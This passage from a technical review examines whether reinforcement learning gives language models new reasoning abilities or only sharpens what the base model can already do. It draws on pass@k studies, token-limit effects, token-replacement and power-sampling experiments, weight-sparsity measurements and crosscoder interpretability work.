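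The crossover is also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In a controlled comparison, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others. These are some of the results:

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
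| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

At k = 256, PPO and Reinforce++ match or slightly beat the base. On MATH500, all six algorithms beat the base, but by at most 1.2 points. The decline in pass@256 under continued GRPO training looks more solid. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's accuracy rose by 3.2 points while its pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems.

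Sampling 32 answers per problem during RL training instead of 8 raised pass@128 a little, and adding a KL penalty lowered it. RL makes a model's answers more alike, so the researchers raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. That helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k.

Unlike the RL-trained models, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored above its base at every k. It is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Yue and colleagues infer that a student can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, whereas current RL methods only sharpen abilities the base model already has. They leave open whether better exploration or larger-scale RL could overcome this limit.

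The distilled model had different training data from the RL models, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with the RL algorithm DAPO. On Minerva, the RL model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the SFT model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL model 55.2%. SFT kept or raised the number of solvable problems on all six tests, while RL lowered it on four and raised it on the two AIME tests. SFT trains the model on solutions it didn't write, which provides a source of new material that RL lacks.

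### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. A language model's guesses are better than random. Large-k scores on such tests must therefore include some lucky guesses, and more of them for a model whose answers vary widely, as a base model's do.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read by hand the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case. The RL model's figures were 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. The curves also kept a similar shape when they removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning.

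Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a larger check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c is now the number of attempts that pass both tests. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model graded each one several times.

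Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its zero-RL version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew, as before. When they counted a correct answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result matters more because that exam took place after the base model's training cutoff. The effect was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, since the base model solved those problems within a few tries, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. They suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too different from DAPO's training data, which consisted of math problems with integer answers.

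The strength of this evidence depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, that would mostly help the base model, which produces more of it, so such errors can't easily explain the RL model's lead. But if the judge rejects valid solutions because they are terse or untidy, it would penalize the base model for its style, which could explain the lead. The researchers checked some hard cases by hand and tried lenient and strict voting rules, but they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

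They also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and a fifth of the model's attempts use sound reasoning. The average reward is then 0.24 and its standard deviation about 0.43. GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of +1.31 and flawed ones −0.33, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though no program checks the reasoning. The argument requires sound reasoning to lead to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. It also requires the model to reason soundly some of the time already, so the theorem is just as compatible with the view that RL sharpens existing ability.

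Guessing can't account for every crossover, because Yue and colleagues also found the base model ahead at large k in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes a full set of unit tests. For short numerical answers, though, Wen and colleagues give good reason to distrust a pass@1,024 score unless someone has graded the reasoning.

### Longer RL on more varied tasks

Nvidia's ProRL project produced the main claim that RL can extend the range of problems a model solves. Its developers argued that earlier studies had trained on a single subject, usually mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, and trained it for 2,000 steps, and later for 3,000, on a mixture that included mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles.

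Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, tested the claim problem by problem. They sampled each model thousands of times on most tests, up to 16,384 times on some puzzles, and sorted 3,404 questions by which of the models solved each one at least once.

| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Only after RL | Only before RL | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
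| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

Version 2 lost more than three problems for each one it gained. Of its 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Results varied widely between puzzles, which the totals don't show. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, against 12% for the starting checkpoint, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tried. On a task about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but fell behind with 1,024, scoring 30% against the starting checkpoint's 40%.

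ProRL's developers appear to have been right about some puzzles, but the overall results favour Yue and colleagues. The count of losses may be somewhat too high because ProRL's final answers vary much less than the starting checkpoint's, which gives it fewer chances to hit a right answer by accident. Wu and colleagues also warn that even rare grading errors matter over thousands of samples. Still, luck seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

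Longer training doesn't seem to be enough to widen coverage. In a separate run, Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics for 300 steps, and its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, the model gained problems partway through training and then lost them. These results match the decline under GRPO in the Omni-MATH experiment. If ProRL did extend what its model could solve, the variety of its training tasks is a more plausible cause than the number of steps, but no one has varied the two separately on this model.

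### Token limits

Every test limits the number of tokens in an answer. If a model needs 20,000 tokens to solve a problem and the limit is 16,384, it fails however many attempts it gets, and the problem looks unsolvable on the pass@k curve. RL often changes how long a model's answers are, so the same limit can cut off one model's answers more often than the other's.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tests whether reported crossovers are statistically established. It compares the two models on the same problems and draws a confidence band around the whole curve of differences. At the usual sample sizes, most reported crossovers at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens are not statistically established. With a 32,000-token limit and 1,060 new competition problems, the crossover was clear for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, and absent for two 7-billion-parameter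 models. Where it occurred, some problems had become several times easier for the model, but on a minority of problems that were initially just as hard, the model now repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, much as in the two-problem example.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models problems as sharing a stock of strategies, and argues on theoretical grounds that any gain in pass@1 then causes a loss in pass@k. If this holds in real training, results from the two 7-billion-parameter models suggest that the loss can be too small to notice at the values of k researchers use.

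A token limit distorts pass@1 too. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) measures the size of this distortion in 20 released RL models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the seven checkpoints they started from. Each model generated eight answers per problem on two physics sets and two mathematics sets, at several token limits. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 and needs independent confirmation.

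Yang divides each change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the part that comes from a change in how often the model answers before the limit. Reliability is the part that comes from a change in how often its finished answers are right. Reach is the part that comes from problems one model can solve and the other apparently can't.

Leaving reach aside for a moment, accuracy under a limit is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct. The change in accuracy then splits exactly into

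finishing = (change in share finished) × (RL model's accuracy when finished)

reliability = (starting checkpoint's share finished) × (change in accuracy when finished)

Suppose the starting checkpoint finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, while the RL model finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 76.5%. Finishing more answers accounts for 0.4 × 0.85, or 34 percentage points, of the gain, and getting more of the finished answers right accounts for 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 points. The model mainly learned to stop in time, but a reader who saw only the two accuracies might think it had become far better at mathematics.

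Something similar happened to ProRL version 2 on physics at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens. The share of finished answers rose from 45% to 99%, and accuracy rose by 17.8 points. Finishing more answers contributed 20.3 points, and the change in reliability contributed −2.6. The negative figure is partly an artefact, because the problems a model newly finishes tend to be hard. When Yang measured reliability only on problems that both models finish, it rose by 2.3 points.

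Across the 20 models, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in scores at limits of 4k and 8k tokens. This share excludes reach and counts both gains and losses, including losses in models that RL had taught to write longer answers than the test allowed. Raising the token limit closed much of the gap between the starting checkpoints and the RL models. On problems where the RL models had finished more often and scored higher at 4k, they averaged 68% and their starting checkpoints averaged 44%. With 64k tokens, the starting checkpoints scored 80%.

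RL still improved the models when the limit was not a problem. For 16 of the 20 models, the starting checkpoint already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points.

To measure reach, Yang takes the problems on which the starting checkpoint finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, and adds up the RL model's score on them. He then subtracts the same sum with the models swapped, since either model can miss a problem by bad luck. Net reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets. He also followed up 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. Further sampling ruled out most of them, because the starting checkpoint solved the problem or the RL model didn't solve it again. In others, the answers differed only in form, which left five problems that only the RL model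 solved.

The definition can understate reach. If the starting checkpoint never solved a problem but left even one of its eight answers unfinished, the RL model's success on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Yang checked this for 16 of the 20 models. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in the thirteen models with a generous training limit, and about a third in the other three. Counting them as reach would raise ProRL version 2's figure to 6.7 points. Eight samples are also far too few to test for the crossover that Yue and colleagues reported at k in the hundreds.

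Most importantly, all seven starting checkpoints were reasoning models that had already been through distillation, not base models. Yang found that further RL enables such models to solve few new problems. This result doesn't establish what RL adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

For contrast, Yang included one pair in which RL started from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. At a limit of 2k tokens, the base model finished 98% of its answers and the RL model 65%. RL had made the answers longer, so a tight limit would understate its benefit, whereas for ProRL version 2 the limit favours RL. Because the bias can go either way, no single correction can repair the existing comparisons. Researchers have to rerun both models with a limit that neither often reaches.

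### What solve rates can show about new ability

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking RL cannot make an impossible solution possible. The dispute must therefore be about how rare a solution has to be to count as missing from the base model.

If a model fails n independent attempts at a problem, its true solve rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 0.3% after 1,024 failures and 31% after eight (3/n is a poor approximation for very small n). If a base model fails a problem 8,192 times and its RL-trained version solves it half the time, that is good evidence of a large change, provided the token limit is adequate and the grader is reliable. Wu and colleagues' puzzle results come closest to this, but their RL training started from a distilled checkpoint.

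Whether such a change counts as new ability depends partly on what the model is for. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker can use a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts, but someone who asks a medical question once can't. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. RL could produce that improvement without teaching the model any new step, and users would reasonably say the model can do something new.

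Solve rates are weak evidence of how a model got its answers. Two models with equal scores may have solved different problems. On one logic test, Wu and colleagues found two models that each solved 12 questions but had only 10 in common. A score also does not distinguish solutions the base model worked out from those it remembered from pretraining. Other methods, such as replacing individual tokens or power sampling, address the mechanism more directly. Power sampling draws from the base model in a way that favours its likelier answers, and it recovers much of RL's gain with no training.

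On the released models, the evidence supports a moderate version of the sharpening view. RL mostly raises the chance of reaching solutions that the starting checkpoint already reaches sometimes, and long training on one subject tends to make the model lose some rare solutions. The evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim that RL never takes a model beyond its base, because some of ProRL's puzzles are exceptions and the AIME result depends on whether correct answers with flawed reasoning count. Experiments with controlled pretraining suggest that both sides can be right, depending on what the base had learned before RL. None of these studies compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero at large k, so the question remains open for the best-known pair.

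## Comparing tokens, weights and internal activations

Counting the problems each model solves requires only their answers. With both sets of weights, researchers can also find where in an answer the two models diverge, which parameters RL changed and how the models' internal states differ. They can also intervene, for example by inserting a few of the RL model's words into the base model's answer to see whether the score rises. Comparing weights requires little more than the files, so researchers have done it even for a model as large as R1-Zero. The other methods require running the models, and the studies below mostly apply them to pairs of models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each, trained on mathematics.

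### Replacing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a base model and its RL-trained version together to generate each answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, without prior SFT, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At every step of a mixed answer, both models rank the possible next tokens given the question and the answer so far. If they rank the same token first, the method samples the next token from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the RL model's top choice.

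The recovery rate measures how much of the RL model's advantage an intervention reproduces:

(accuracy with the intervention − base accuracy) / (RL accuracy − base accuracy)

The base model scored 10.00%, the mixture 18.44% and the RL model 19.32%. The mixture therefore gained 8.44 points over the base model, compared with 9.32 for the RL model, a recovery rate of about 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues give 90.5%, presumably from unrounded scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.0% to 108.6%. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the mixture's tokens.

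| Intervention on the base model | Accuracy (%) | Share of RL gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 0% |
| Force the first word to be "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| Force "Alright", then use the base's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74 | 51% |
| Use the RL model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.44 | 90.5% |
| Force "Wait" at section headers that follow a formula | 4.48 | −59% |
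| For comparison: the RL model alone | 19.32 | 100% |

The RL model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model opens in many different ways. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points, and most of this depended on using the RL model's tokens. Using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

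The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for the base model, but this habit alone doesn't seem to explain its success. Forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule more than halved the base model's accuracy. Under another rule, which forced the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Zhang and colleagues also examined 38 correct mixed answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openers, pause words or the prefix "Re". A well-placed "Wait" may still help. In one correct answer, it came after a total of 809 and was followed by a check for double-counting.

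The intervention is larger than the 4% figure suggests. Mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 tokens from the RL model on average. The base model continued from text that included these tokens, so an early replacement could change everything after it. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, which averaged 3,248 tokens, and almost as long as the RL model's, which averaged 6,504. The mixed and RL averages are close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, so many answers were probably cut off, and the scores might change under a longer limit.

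Replacement is also relevant to the pass@k dispute. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 61.4% of the problems, the base model 61.6% and the mixture 67.5%. The mixture's lead is statistically clear over the RL model but not over the base model. RL's better token choices therefore don't have to come with its loss of variety. The mixture is useful for research but impractical for answering questions, because both models have to run for every token.

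### Can sharpening the base model do the same?

If RL merely made the base model's likelier answers more frequent, researchers should be able to get the same result by sharpening the base's probabilities directly. Power sampling, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025, attempts this without any training. It aims to draw each complete answer with a probability proportional to

(probability of the answer under the base model)^α

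Zhang and colleagues set α to 4. An answer twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a base model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, twelve continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 5%. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Raising the first-token probabilities to the fourth power favours A, which gets 84%. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power favours B, which gets more than 99%.

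Power sampling uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to approximate the distribution over answers, because there are too many possible answers to list. It drafts some text, repeatedly rewrites parts of it, and accepts or rejects each rewrite under a rule that favours more likely text.

Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three bases and found much smaller gains. These are their accuracies for Qwen3-4B-Base:

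| Test (accuracy, %) | Base, ordinary sampling | Base, top token each time | Power sampling | Token replacement | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.10 | 71.80 | 73.45 | 85.25 | 84.37 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00 | 16.67 | 9.58 | 23.13 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.58 | 13.33 | 13.75 | 21.04 | 22.92 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 17.7% of the RL gain for this model, 19.2% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 26.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. Token replacement recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain. On AIME, power sampling was not consistently better than taking the base model's top token each time. It also raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because language models give repetitive text a high probability.

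Power sampling therefore recovers much less of RL's gain on hard problems than Karan and Du's MATH-500 results suggested. Zhang and colleagues tested one main configuration under one token limit, and other settings might do better. There is still reason to expect a gap, because GRPO raises the probability of answers that earn a reward, whereas power sampling raises the probability of answers that were already likely, and the most likely answer to a hard problem is often wrong.

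### Disagreements at uncertain points

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) examined where base models and their RL-trained versions disagree. It compared four pairs on MATH-500: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each with a GRPO-trained version, and Qwen2.5-7B with a PPO-trained version. The base model wrote each answer by always taking its top token, and the researchers recorded the RL model's top token at every position.

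The RL model's top choice differed from the base model's at about 1% to 4% of positions. At almost all of these, its choice was among the base model's five most likely tokens, with an average rank between 2.1 and 2.4. A table in the paper shows the choice falling outside the top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, although the text says this never happened.

The disagreements mostly occurred where the base model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy:

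−(sum over tokens v of P(v) × log P(v))

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. Entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher where the models disagreed than where they agreed. RL seems to have changed which of several plausible continuations ranked first, without changing routine text.

Akgül and colleagues then inserted the RL model's token at each disagreement and reproduced its accuracy exactly. This match follows almost by construction, though they treat it as evidence that the few replacements cause the gain. Both models always take their top token, so replacing the base model's token wherever the two disagree produces the RL model's own answer. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is more informative because the base model samples the other tokens and could diverge from the RL model's answer. Even there, the top choices that the two models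 share keep the mixture close to the RL model.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers inserted the RL model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, without checking whether the models disagreed. This matched the RL model's performance on one pair of models and came close on another, with only 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens inserted. The base model's uncertainty can therefore be used to locate many of the important decisions, but the RL model is still needed to supply the right token.

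The researchers also built a cheaper training method, ReasonMaxxer, on these findings. It samples 20 answers to each problem from the base model and keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong answers. It then trains a small adapter to favour the choices at high-entropy positions in the right answers and avoid those in the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 70.6% on MATH-500, compared with 65.6% and 73.2% for two released RL models. The training cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for the RL models.

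The method scores each answer against others to the same problem with the same normalization as GRPO, so it resembles one round of RL on a fixed set of samples, although Akgül and colleagues call it RL-free. The result suggests that RL on small models wastes much of its computation, but it doesn't show that a base model can improve without learning from rewards.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights themselves. Their measure is

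update sparsity = number of unchanged weights / total number of weights

"Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models" reports that 86.0% of the weights were the same in DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. Across ten comparisons, the share of unchanged weights ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%. Six of these comparisons involved DPO or related methods that don't sample new answers during training. In the other four, which were RL runs, the range was 68.5% to 86.0%. SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

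The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across layers. To test whether training only these weights was enough, the researchers froze all the others and repeated a run with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The new model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the original, and 90.5% of its weights matched the original's.

Later work challenged the meaning of these counts. Developers usually run and release models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity*, a 2026 paper on communication-efficient distributed RL, finds that RL's gradients are dense, so training produces updates for most weights, but many are too small to appear after rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. If each training step moves the weight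 by 0.000003, it takes about 26 steps in the same direction before the bfloat16 value changes.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same effect in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The changes at each weight update were much less sparse in 32-bit numbers than in bfloat16. These measurements cover single updates rather than the total change over training.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also criticized how Mukherjee and colleagues decided that a weight was unchanged. The earlier study ignored any difference up to 0.00001, so a weight of 0.00005 could change by a fifth and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a test that detects any change in the stored bfloat16 value.

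| Starting checkpoint | Later model | Training | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, version 2 | Reinforce++ | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

RL still left far more weights unchanged than SFT, but when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity also falls as RL continues, which fits the low figure for the unusually long ProRL run. The share of unchanged weights therefore depends on the learning rate and length of training as well as on the method. Zhu and colleagues did not remeasure R1-Zero, so its 86.0% figure still uses the older tolerance.

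Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, and that the base model's structure also steers RL towards certain weights. Training software commonly accumulates updates in a 32-bit copy of the weights, so small updates in the same direction can eventually add up to a visible change. The researchers compared one layer across five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint. For pairs of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. This overlap averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

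Rounding could also explain part of that overlap. All five runs started from the same weights, and rounding is less likely to erase a small change to a small weight than the same change to a large one. The same weights would therefore tend to show changes in every run even if RL's updates were equally large for all weights. A fairer estimate of the overlap expected by chance would compare weights of similar size.

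Whatever the correct number of changed weights is, we can infer little from it about the effect on behaviour. Changing 14% of the weights in a 671-billion-parameter model still means changing about 94 billion numbers.

### One dictionary for two models

A model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Single numbers in these lists seldom have a clear meaning, probably because models represent more concepts than they have numbers available. A sparse autoencoder tries to break the activations into more interpretable parts, called features. For a list of activations x, it computes

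f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The list f gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line uses the features to rebuild the activations as x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example "start of a new reasoning step".

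Autoencoders trained separately on two models can't be compared directly, because feature 2,026 in one has no connection with feature 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to both models. It computes f from both sets of activations and uses a separate W_dec to rebuild each. If a feature's column has length a in the base model's W_dec and length b in the RL model's, then

b / (a + b)

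shows where the feature belongs. A value near 0.5 means that both models use it, and a value near 1 means that it is specific to the RL model.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) applied crosscoders to Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained an SFT version and an RL version of each base on the same dataset. They then compared each version with its base separately, and compared all three models in a joint dictionary. SFT produced many features that scored above 0.8, some close to 1, while RL produced far fewer. The most SFT-specific features appeared early and remained, but the most RL-specific ones kept changing until late in training.

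These counts depend on the crosscoder's training objective. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, warn that the commonly used L1 sparsity penalty can cause two errors. In shrinkage, the penalty pushes a weak contribution towards zero, which can make a shared feature look specific to one model. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. Shi and colleagues used an L1-type penalty, so some of their model-specific features may be spurious.

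Crosscoders can also miss real changes. A small, narrow change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so training tends to use the crosscoder's limited features for what the models share. Kassem and colleagues designed a variant with a separate term in the training objective for the difference between the models. They tested it on ten models fine-tuned to have particular unusual behaviours, not on base-RL pairs. RL appears to change Shi and colleagues' models only a little, but until someone applies such a method to them, it will be hard to tell how much of that result is due to the crosscoder missing changes.

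### Changing features to test what they do

Shi and colleagues also tested whether particular features affected the answers. From five tests of science and common sense, they collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They found 50 features in the 4B pair and 16 in the 7B pair that were more active in the RL model on all five tests. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Raising them in the base models corrected the answers to 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions.

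The way the questions were selected makes these figures hard to interpret. The RL model had answered all of them correctly and the base model had answered all of them wrongly, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. On a four-option question, switching from a wrong answer to one of the other three at random would give the correct answer a third of the time. Several of the reported gains are about that size, and the main results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen features.

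Another reason for doubt is that Shi and colleagues report a MATH500 score of 26.0% for Qwen3-4B-Base, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 71.1%. Shi and colleagues also report that it scored 20.1% on the five-option CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing. Their prompts or scoring may have understated the base model's ability. If so, some of the features could control how a model presents its answer.

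*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of such features. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Their main model started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already post-trained. About ten features accounted for most of the change in the layer they studied. The features that RL strengthened mostly tracked arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps.

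Adding these features to the starting model's activations raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required format to count as correct, compared with 17.5% for the RL-trained model. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored format, so the features mainly helped the model format answers it could already reach. Further RL did improve the answers themselves, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps.

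Outside mathematics, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call external tools. It used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Strengthening one of the features reserved for the RL model raised that model's rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. With an ordinary crosscoder, a 70-point gain required 33 features.

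The evidence is too weak to conclude that RL stored tool use in one feature. The crosscoder's design forces some features to be exclusive, and the researchers picked the best result from many settings. The RL model also had an oddly low starting score, choosing correctly on only 19% of 100 prompts. Just passing its activations through the crosscoders raised this to 50.1% on average. Replacing activations with a lossy copy normally makes a model worse, so the intervention may have fixed a problem with the test conditions as well as strengthening a skill.

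Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, modelled the difference between two models directly. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which transforms the activations at each token. A transcoder adapter T learns a sparse correction to the base model's block:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_later(x)

The researchers added the adapters to the base model's MLPs and kept the later model's other components, which typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain. A language model classified about 8% of a sample of adapter features as related to reasoning. Another 37% responded to technical content, and 48% looked like features found in any language model. About 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total, led the model to produce words such as "wait". Removing them cut the length of answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests.

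This study used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the features show what the distilled model gained by imitating R1's answers, not what RL would have changed in the same base. Oat-Zero-7B, a zero-RL model trained from the same Qwen base, would allow a direct comparison. If adapters fitted to it also contained thousands of removable "wait" features, this would suggest that RL can produce the habit without imitating a teacher model.

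## Repeating R1-Zero's training from released base models

Researchers have to run the RL again to find out what a different reward, algorithm or set of questions would have done, because comparing two finished checkpoints can't show this. By the spring of 2025, several groups had tried zero RL on public bases much smaller than DeepSeek's. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten bases with one simple recipe. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aimed to match DeepSeek's own result on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a recipe that needed little compute and examined what the bases could do before RL.

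| Project | Base | RL problems | Algorithm | Result | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten bases, 0.5B to 32B | About 8,000 per run, from GSM8K and MATH | GRPO without division by answer length | Average over six tests rose by 9 to 22 points | Code, models |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | 129,000, of which 57,000 appear to be public | PPO | 32B model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024 | Code, settings, data, models |
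| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 with whole-number answers | Modified GRPO | AIME 2024 rose from near 0% to 50% | Code, data |
| Oat-Zero (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, difficulty levels 3 to 5 | Modified GRPO | AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3% | Code, models |

### Accuracy rose on every base

Zeng and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers and kept most settings the same for every model. But they matched the difficulty of the problems to each base model, because weak models learned nothing from hard problems.

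| Base | Problems | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
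| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

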